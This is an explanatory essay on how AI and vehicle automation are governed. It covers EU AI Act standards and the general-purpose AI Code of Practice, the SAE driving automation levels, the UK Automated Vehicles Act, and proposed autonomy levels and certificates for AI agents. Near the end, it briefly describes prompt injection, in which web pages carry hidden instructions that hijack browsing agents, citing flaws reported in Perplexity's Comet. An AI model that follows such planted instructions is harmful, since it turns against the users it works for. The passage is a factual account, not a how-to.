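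The EU limits this kind of shopping, because only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of compliance. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when CEN and CENELEC were working on theirs, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act used "risk" in different senses and that their management systems had different aims. Firms that had invested in the international standard could not rely on it alone to meet the Act's rules.

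Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) uses surveys of businesses in the United States and Europe to argue that, when private bodies write global rules, success depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones. European countries mostly have one national body that gathers views and feeds them into ISO and IEC early. American standards bodies are numerous and compete with each other, so American firms tend to hear about proposals late and respond without a common position. In financial reporting, where the American system is more centralised, the advantage is reversed. Applied to AI, the theory implies that those organised enough to comment on the first drafts have an advantage. European national bodies would therefore have an edge in ISO, and a larger one in CEN, where they hold the votes. It is less clear whether this edge survives when a handful of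 American companies employ so many of the people who understand the most capable models.

### JTC 21 and the missing standards

CEN and CENELEC created their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two organizations for standards on high-risk systems, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

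The drafts had problems with their content as well as their timing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against a checklist that includes, for example, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

In autumn 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. Then in October the boards adopted the measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most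 delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote and save the comments for the next version.

Normally a committee may skip the final vote only if it has accepted no technical changes. Under the emergency rule, a country could point out a real flaw at the enquiry and the flawed text could still be published. Several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC called the plan exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, the committee received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, ETUC reports.

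The draft on cybersecurity went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date given in the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Drafts on risk management and logging reached the same stage that month. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, was further ahead. Its entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June, so it seems to have had its final vote despite the shortcut. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). By late October it was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were still in development.

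Meanwhile, legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Ministers adopted the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. The Act still defines which systems are high-risk, but those systems don't have to meet the rules until these dates.

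Farrell and Saloner assume that delay hurts firms, which is doubtful here because providers of high-risk systems gained extra time from it. The committee could have been slow without anyone stalling on purpose, since it was translating a new law into tests for a new technology, and the Commission made its request more than a year before the law was final. Simcoe's theory also fits the slow pace, but one committee's experience isn't enough to distinguish it from these simpler explanations.

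The first deadline was also very ambitious: the Commission originally allowed under two years for EN 18286, which took less than three and a half from the request to its citation. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission now wants to cut this to four. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute, and clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready. Letting in other organisations could speed up the work, but would also bring back some of the forum shopping that the present system prevents.

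### The Code of Practice

By October 2026, the European Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

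The drafting began with an online meeting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including model developers, other businesses, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. They joined four working groups, but thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, took comments on each, and met the developers in separate workshops. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act.

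There was no ballot, so the chairs did not need a two-thirds majority, and objectors had no procedure for registering sustained opposition. This is probably much of the reason the process took under ten months. Without a ballot, the chairs also had to guess how much the developers would accept, because the code was voluntary and would have been useless if no major developer had signed it.

The first draft, in November, was an outline with many open questions, while later drafts contained specific commitments. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to address. The third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Civil society groups criticised this change, which resembles turning a requirement into a note. The final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological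 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves developers to define their own risk tiers.

The finished code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By 1 August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

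Most of the big developers thus accepted a text on which they had no vote. The chairs may have found a fair compromise, or the developers may have already obtained what they most wanted through the comments and workshops. The list of signatures is consistent with both explanations, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code placed at least some burden on developers.

### Capture and expertise

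Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about JTC 21's work. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and that the public could not check this because the experts' employers were secret. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up the minutes and ensure a better balance of interests. It also argued that because the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, those who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

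The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It also thought it reasonable for companies to take an active part, since they are the main users of the standards. According to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management.

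The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it looks, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainants wanted to know about those ties. A head count is also a poor guide to who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The EU funds some of the groups that represent wider interests, but its grant to ETUC averages €366,000 a year and covers all of ETUC's work on standards, not just AI. The Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics on the committee's balance, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

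Someone who has never trained or tested a large model will struggle to write a good test for one, so committees have good reason to include companies with that expertise. But a standard also sets how much error or risk is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority on that. The two decisions are hard to separate in practice, because whoever chooses the test often decides how strict it is. The need for expertise is therefore a poor reason to hide which companies take part.

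The Commission has some control. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee, and it can refuse to cite a finished standard. But it insists that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard fits the law. It also refused to release working papers, arguing that drafts are not yet law and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

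The Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision dated 25 November, according to the case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, however, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026). Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be an easy first step, and would show whether the campaigners are right about who dominates the committee.

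## Levels of driving automation and their entry into law

SAE International first published the levels of driving automation in January 2014, in a document known as J3016, to provide a shared vocabulary. Regulators later attached duties to the levels and now use them to help determine which test cars need a permit and which crashes a manufacturer must report. The current edition of J3016 is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

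### How the six levels work

J3016 defines its levels using three concepts. One is the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic choices such as where to go and when.

A feature's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in. It might be motorways in fair weather, or a few mapped streets in one city.

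The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

A feature's level depends on who does each part, and on whether the conditions are limited.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
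| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Person, when needed | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the centre of the lane, it is Level 2, and the driver must still watch the road throughout. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards a level, because a system has to do its part of the driving continuously. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either, because it ignores the traffic ahead.

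The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to drivers, because at Level 3 they may stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. The system should then keep driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the system can always reach a safe stop by itself. A Level 3 car may be able to do this when there is an empty hard shoulder, but not on a bridge without one.

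A driverless taxi's level can depend on what its remote staff do. Suppose the taxi gets stuck behind a double-parked van and calls its control centre. It is Level 3 if someone there steers it around the van with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the taxi drives itself around. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, used this example in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and called the distinction one of the "thorniest issues" in the latest revision.

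The level numbers are a poor guide to technical difficulty. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that the scale combines what a system does with where it can do it. It therefore calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning the numbers are only names, and rules out fractions such as 2.5.

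### What the maker promises

A level describes how the maker intends the person and the system to share the driving. In SAE's words, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and no set of tests could conclusively verify one. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle is still Level 5. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still responsible for taking over, even though they are failing to do so.

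Suppose two cars have the same cameras, radar and computer, and both can steer and keep their distance on a motorway. One maker sells its feature as Level 2 and tells drivers to watch the road at all times. The other sells its feature as Level 3 in traffic jams and tells drivers they may look away until the car alerts them. In each car, the driver is reading a phone when a mattress falls off the lorry in front. Under J3016, the Level 2 driver has neglected her part of the task, but the Level 3 driver has done nothing wrong, because reacting to the mattress was the system's job.

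The second maker can't earn the higher level just by changing the manual. Its software must handle every relevant event within its domain, notice when it is about to leave that domain, and give the driver enough warning. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but Wendling classed it as Level 2 because the system does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong.

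Labelling a feature too low is harder to detect. Even if the first car ran the same software as the second, its maker could tell drivers to keep watching and call the feature Level 2. J3016 bases the roles on both the system's design and the instructions to the user, so an outsider would struggle to prove this label wrong. The maker might be sensibly cautious about a system it hasn't finished testing, or it might want to avoid the duties that a law attaches to Level 3. Uber and Tesla have each argued with California's regulator over whether their cars fell below that level.

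The levels also don't measure safety. A Level 2 feature may work very well while a Level 4 taxi drives badly. J3016 imposes no requirements, and SAE warns against concluding that a feature is "unsafe" or "non-compliant" because it doesn't meet the definition of a higher level. SAE calls the levels descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal. But J3016 also lists answering questions about the scope of laws and regulations as one purpose of standardising the levels. SAE expected legislators to use its vocabulary but left them to decide what legal consequences each level should have.

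### How the scale was negotiated

Numbered levels of automation are much older than self-driving cars. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the person.

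Their scale ranks authority over decisions, which suits a task with distinct steps. It suits driving less well, because nobody could approve every small movement of a steering wheel. J3016 instead divides up the continuous work of driving.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber produced another ten-level scale in the late 1990s, for work such as air traffic control and piloting. According to Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *Technology and Society*, it was meant to help designers compare ways of dividing the work, not to push them towards the highest level. Sheridan himself later wrote of "the difficulty, even impossibility" of turning such scales into useful design tools.

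SAE set up its committee on automated driving in 2011. Wendling, then an engineer at Mercedes-Benz, led the group responsible for definitions. In Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means*, she recalled that the existing terms were vague or misleading. "Driverless", for example, could describe an empty car or one whose driver had briefly stopped driving. Roboticists took "autonomous" to imply a machine that used no outside information, while lawyers took it to imply one that made its own rules.

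Two government bodies published scales before SAE did. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) included one in a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. BASt's scale is the closest ancestor of SAE's levels, which SAE describes as "technical rather than legal". It ran from "driver only" to "full automation", but even at the top level the system had limits that it had to recognise.

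The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a scale from 0 to 4 the same year, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The scale treated momentary interventions as automation, so electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, put a car at Level 1, whereas the same car is at Level 0 under J3016. NHTSA's Level 4 covered any vehicle that could drive an entire trip without needing a person, wherever the trip was.

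SAE's group reviewed the German scale, talked to its authors and adopted most of it, aiming to change only what was necessary. Its main addition was Level 5, for systems with no limits on where they could drive. NHTSA's top level, Level 4, had included both a taxi confined to one city and a car that could drive anywhere. Under J3016, the taxi was Level 4 and the car was Level 5. The international association of carmakers then aligned its own version of the German levels with SAE's and added a sixth level.

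Nobody had built a vehicle that belonged in the new class, Level 5. In 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo, said he was not sure that anyone ever would. Stayton and Stilgoe call Level 5 utopian, because a car that can drive in Phoenix might be unable to drive in Rome or New Delhi. SAE's definition is somewhat less demanding than the name suggests, since a car that could drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if only legal or commercial reasons kept it out of Canada and Mexico.

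SAE revised J3016 in 2016 and 2018, and by the second revision the text had tripled in length. In 2018 SAE and ISO also formed a joint working group, which produced the 2021 edition. The group kept the six levels but removed North American jargon, separated remote driving from remote assistance, and grouped Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support". ISO issued the same text as a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter type of document than a full international standard.

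No later edition has replaced ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), though it is listed as "to be revised". The entry from DIN, the German standards body, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, shows that work on a successor began in August 2023. The successor is being drafted as a Technical Specification, not a full standard.

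### American regulators adopt it

NHTSA gave up its own scale in September 2016, when its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* adopted SAE's definitions, which it summarised as "who does what, when". The policy called vehicles at Level 3 and above "highly automated" and aimed most of its guidance at them. SAE issued a revised J3016 the same month and planned to offer it free of licence fees so that legislatures could adopt it more easily.

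Manufacturers were to assign their own levels. NHTSA would review the choice and advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. This followed normal American practice, in which carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. But those standards generally come with tests that a regulator can repeat. J3016 has no such test for a level, so NHTSA had a much weaker basis for challenging a company's classification.

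The policy was guidance, and NHTSA said it did not intend states to turn its guidance on vehicle performance into legal requirements. State legislators and regulators used the levels anyway. California's 2018 testing rules, for example, used SAE's Levels 3, 4 and 5 to define the vehicles they covered.

NHTSA turned the levels into regulatory tiers in 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and a wider range of crashes involving systems at Levels 3 to 5.

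The maker's intention can be an awkward legal criterion, as test cars show. Suppose a company is testing a future Level 4 taxi with a safety driver, who watches the road and intervenes when necessary. SAE International still classifies the feature as Level 4, because the level depends on the design intended for production. Stayton and Stilgoe argue that a vehicle that needs a backup driver can be no higher than Level 3 in practice.

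SAE's position is the correct reading of J3016, and it helps regulators because a company can't escape rules for automated cars just by putting an employee behind the wheel. But Stayton and Stilgoe are right about the danger on the road, where everyone depends on an attentive human regardless of what the company hopes to sell later. A safety rule for testing needs to cover that person's attention and training, which aren't part of the level.

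### What critics say the levels do

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised autonomy levels in a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, two years before J3016 appeared. The board recommended that the Pentagon stop debating how to define levels. It proposed a framework for considering how people and machines share the work at different stages of a mission, and what designers gain and lose with each arrangement.

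Stayton and Stilgoe quote the board's complaint that people wrongly took levels to mean that a computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle stays at one level, and that each level is harder than the one below. J3016 addresses the second mistake by classifying features instead of vehicles. One car can have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway feature at Level 2 and automatic valet parking at Level 4, and the driver can switch between them. But companies and journalists still talk about "a Level 4 car".

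The third mistake has been especially persistent. Level 3 may be harder to achieve than Level 4, because Level 3 depends on a distracted person taking over safely, yet engineers often treat this as a surprise. Stayton and Stilgoe blame the scale itself for such misunderstandings. Readers expect 4 to be better than 3, even though SAE calls the numbers nominal. J3016's own list of changes to the German scale includes distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels".

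They also object that the levels don't account for a vehicle's surroundings. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport were both Level 4, though they had little in common. London's Victoria Line has run automatically since 1968 because its designers controlled the environment around the trains. J3016 puts such conditions in the operational design domain, which manufacturers must describe separately. Only the level is short enough for a headline, but SAE International agrees that an accurate description needs both the level and the domain.

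*Talking about automated vehicles* (Hopkins and Schwanen, 2021) makes a more political criticism, arguing that the levels have "performative effects", meaning that they help to shape the technology they describe. Hopkins and Schwanen see the levels as part of a way of talking about transport that experts dominate and that puts technology first. They want more attention to particular places and to the social side of mobility. If people accept a ladder that ends in full automation, a city may focus on when Level 5 will arrive without considering whether it would prefer to improve its buses.

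*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) provides modest support for this. In a workshop with seven experts from research, government and the car industry, the researchers found that manufacturers use the levels in internal meetings to set rough goals for new models. But engineers switch to descriptions of specific features when detailed work begins, and policymakers do much the same when they draft rules. Seven people can't show how common this is, and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to pursue automation even without a scale.

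The evidence that the levels mislead drivers is also weaker than critics often imply. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached the European market. Product names are at least as likely a cause of this belief as SAE's numbers. The same research found that drivers feel less responsible when a system's name includes "auto" instead of "assist". The owner's manuals that Kim and colleagues examined, including those for Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, did not mention the levels.

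An article in Communications of the ACM treats fatal crashes as symptoms of a failed framework of levels. The risk it describes is real, because people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. But the risk comes from asking drivers to supervise, and the same car would be just as dangerous without an assigned level. The levels may still add to the risk if they encourage companies to see supervised automation as a natural step toward higher levels.

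Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki raise a more technical objection to Level 3. In a 2018 paper, described in University of Tsukuba slides, they ask what happens if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Under J3016, the system disengages "an appropriate time" after the request, which seems dangerous if the driver has fainted. SAE answers that the vehicle may have a separate "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane, but J3016 does not require one and treats it as outside the classification. A company could therefore sell a correctly labelled Level 3 car that handles this emergency badly, unless some other rule prevents it.

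### The committee's reply, and the alternatives

In the SAE International interview, Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and consistent. She said its critics could not have their argument without its vocabulary. She also said that it was an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", for whom SAE had made a simplified chart.

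She was firmest about "Level 2-Plus", a marketing term for systems that seem to fall between Levels 2 and 3. She said there is no such level, because a person either has to keep watching or doesn't. A company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability, and its competitors would probably expose it.

This is a good answer to the charge that the levels are arbitrary, because it is useful to know who should be watching the road, and a fractional level would make that less clear. The claim about the audience is less convincing, since SAE International lists usefulness in "law, media, and public discourse" among the document's guiding principles. And competitors have much less reason to expose a company that labels its system too low, because the company isn't promising customers anything the car can't do.

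Several alternatives are aimed at drivers. Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, offers categories based on what the person must do, to complement SAE's levels. BASt, whose scale SAE largely copied, now describes automation to the public as three unnumbered modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. Kim and colleagues favour a detailed scheme for experts that separates a system's abilities from the person's responsibilities, with a few simple modes for everyone else. They concede that writing a clearly better classification is not easy. An earlier study they discuss looked for clearer names for the levels but found no best choice for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

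### The UK's self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, applies a "self-driving test" to vehicles instead of using the levels. The Act resulted from a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

The test has two parts. First, the vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Second, the vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

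Like J3016, the first part depends on what the maker intends. The second adds a judgement of performance, which SAE deliberately left out. The Secretary of State must authorise the vehicle, so the maker doesn't have the final word on either part. An authorisation covers specific features and sets where and in what circumstances each may drive, so the operational design domain becomes part of the legal permission.

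Each authorised feature is then classed by whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person inside the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the feature is engaged. If the feature needs no such person, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

These classes don't match SAE's levels. A feature that drives on the motorway, can always stop safely by itself, and hands over to the driver at the exit is Level 4 under J3016, and the person in the driving seat is a passenger. Under the Act, that person would normally be a user-in-charge, who must hold a licence and be fit to drive. The Act also deals with Inagaki and Sheridan's fainting driver. To be authorised, a feature that hands over to a user-in-charge must give enough warning, and the vehicle must be able to cope safely if nobody responds.

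The main change is to criminal liability. While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The protection ends once the car has signalled her to take over and the time allowed has run out. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's roadworthiness.

Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. The government can fine this company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Concealing or misrepresenting safety information can be a crime.

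A separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective before being paid. The 2024 Act ties this scheme to authorised vehicles.

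The driver of the Level 2 car who failed to notice the mattress would be responsible like any other driver. The Act would protect the driver of the Level 3 car only if the government had authorised the feature and she was using it within the permitted conditions, so a manufacturer's claim to Level 3 alone would not help her in court.

The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice. The hardest question will probably be how to show that a vehicle is safe enough, which J3016 does not address and which must be settled for every authorisation under the Act.

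The Act deals better with companies that overstate their vehicles' autonomy than with those that understate it. It creates offences for marketing that could confuse people into thinking an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, which is a stronger deterrent than the embarrassment Wendling had in mind. But a company with a very capable system can still sell it as driver assistance, never apply for authorisation, and leave legal responsibility with the driver.

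## Levels of autonomy proposed for AI agents

Several groups have proposed autonomy levels for AI agents. Like the driving levels, these describe how a system and a person share the work. Most of the schemes have five or six levels, but they measure different things, so the same level number can refer to quite different divisions of work.

### Earlier scales

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI vocabulary, numbers its levels from 0 to 6. Levels 0 to 5 resemble those in J3016, running from no automation through assistance to full automation. Only Level 6 counts as autonomy, and a system reaches it only if it can change its own goals or intended use without outside control. The standard would therefore class an agent that fixes software bugs all night on request as automated rather than autonomous.

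Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. Its separate autonomy scale rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *Defining AI Agents* reports that higher autonomy becomes possible as capabilities progress, while Anthropic describes autonomy in this scheme as a separate choice about deployment. Both can be true if capability limits how much autonomy is possible and people choose a level within that limit. The scale uses "agent" for full autonomy, but most products now sold as agents are not fully autonomous.

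Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation. At Level 1 a system can do one automated task, at Level 2 it can do a range of them, and at Level 5 it can do every task without oversight. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore reflects greater breadth, which they rank separately as generality.

### Five roles for the user

The scale by Feng and colleagues, which the TrustX framework adopted, avoids this problem because it defines each level only by what is left for the user to do.

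| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Direct all the work and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over the agent's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with advice | Comment, request changes, pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Provide passwords, clear obstacles, approve consequential actions |
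| 5 | Observer | Agent | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

In their example, an agent researches the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 2, it reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At Level 4, it asks the user for any passwords it needs, skips other articles it can't open, and chooses its own datasets. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a format it has already picked, whereas a Level 3 agent would have asked what kind of report the user wanted.

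Feng and colleagues see different levels as suited to different uses, and don't treat higher levels as better. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 2 for people who want to learn a skill, while Level 4 suits jobs with many minor decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may usually outweigh its benefits, except in closed test environments and in work so complex that a user would only introduce errors.

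*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 products, using public documents and developers' comments instead of tests. Many products covered several levels. A chat product could be at Level 1 in ordinary conversation and Levels 3 to 5 when doing "deep research". HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, was at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer designed an agent and Level 5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

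The index also shows that levels on different scales correspond only loosely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an intermediate level at which a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues equate this with Feng's Level 2, although the description seems at least as close to Level 3 or 4.

Three schemes from 2026 add factors that the user's role doesn't capture. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps Feng's levels but adds a second scale for the reach of an agent's actions. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. The user has the same role as approver whether the agent is renaming a file or deleting a customer database.

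*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines six levels by the rights a system exercises with no human present at the moment of action. The right to use tools begins at Level 3, to take actions at Level 4 and to delegate to other agents at Level 5. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), the organisation that deploys an agent sets an "Allowed Autonomy Level" according to how much accountability it will accept. There are five such levels. At the third, people supervise the agent and can interrupt it and reverse its actions, while at the fifth they only set policies.

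### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

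A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates. Commercial agents change so often that certifiers would probably spend much of their time deciding which updates count as minor.

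Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with a tester available to help. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, the tester starts approving and rejecting its actions, as a Level 4 user would. The tester becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds, and the agent's level is set by how much help it needed.

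This procedure partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose two agents never consult anyone. The more capable one passes alone and is rated Level 5. The other fails alone and, because it cannot accept help, fails every later round too, so it gets no level even though it is just as unsupervised. Recording when an agent asks for help, and whether it waits for the answer, would stay closer to their definition of autonomy.

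A low autonomy level wouldn't prove that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that can do so after one approval from the user. If the user is likely to approve, the two agents carry similar risks.

### A scale for liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the policy institute Interface, uses autonomy levels to help decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Its five levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, what it can access, and whether the user or the system decides when and how to act. At Levels 1 and 2 the user remains largely liable. At Level 5 more liability falls on the developers, including whoever built the underlying model or the software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that a victim needn't work out which one made the mistake.

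The brief is inconsistent about how much responsibility the user of a Level 3 agent bears. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3, but in the main text users are "in charge" up to Level 3 and liability moves away from them only at Level 4.

Interface expects courts to use the levels mainly when judging whether someone took reasonable care. It also suggests that Level 5 agents might be dangerous enough for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Developers would then have a reason to keep their agents at Level 3 or 4 by adding controls such as approval for financial transactions.

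The scale borrows from UK vehicle law. Interface describes that law as relying on levels of autonomy, but the 2024 Act has no such levels. Its protection for the person in the driving seat depends on whether the government has authorised the feature as self-driving. Interface acknowledges that agents have no such authorisation, so their users have no official assurance of safety.

Interface also sees a moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, a careless user could escape blame by choosing the most autonomous agent available and ignoring it. Interface therefore wants users to stay responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it. That seems right, but it means an agent's autonomy level determines less about liability than the scale suggests, because a court would still have to examine what the user should have known and done.

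### Where the comparison with driving fails

J3016 can give a feature a single level partly because driving is one task with the same parts for everyone, so the standard can list those parts and specify who performs each. An agent's task depends on what the user asks for. The same assistant might sort email unsupervised but need permission to send money, and averaging the two would produce a level that isn't very informative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* instead sets a level for each class of task, at the point where the expected harm balances the cost of human review. This is a sensible way to run an agent, but it produces a table of permissions rather than one level for the product.

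The maker of a driving feature also defines the domain in which it operates. A robotaxi operator can choose which streets to serve and map them beforehand, whereas an agent that browses the web must read pages written by strangers. Some of these pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers found several vulnerabilities to this attack in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. The comparison with driving works better for agents like HubSpot's, which mostly act on a company's internal databases.

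Another difficulty is that AI agents have no general equivalent of the safe stop that a Level 4 car must be able to make. Pausing an agent while it summarises a report is harmless, but pausing it halfway through paying staff leaves the rest unpaid.

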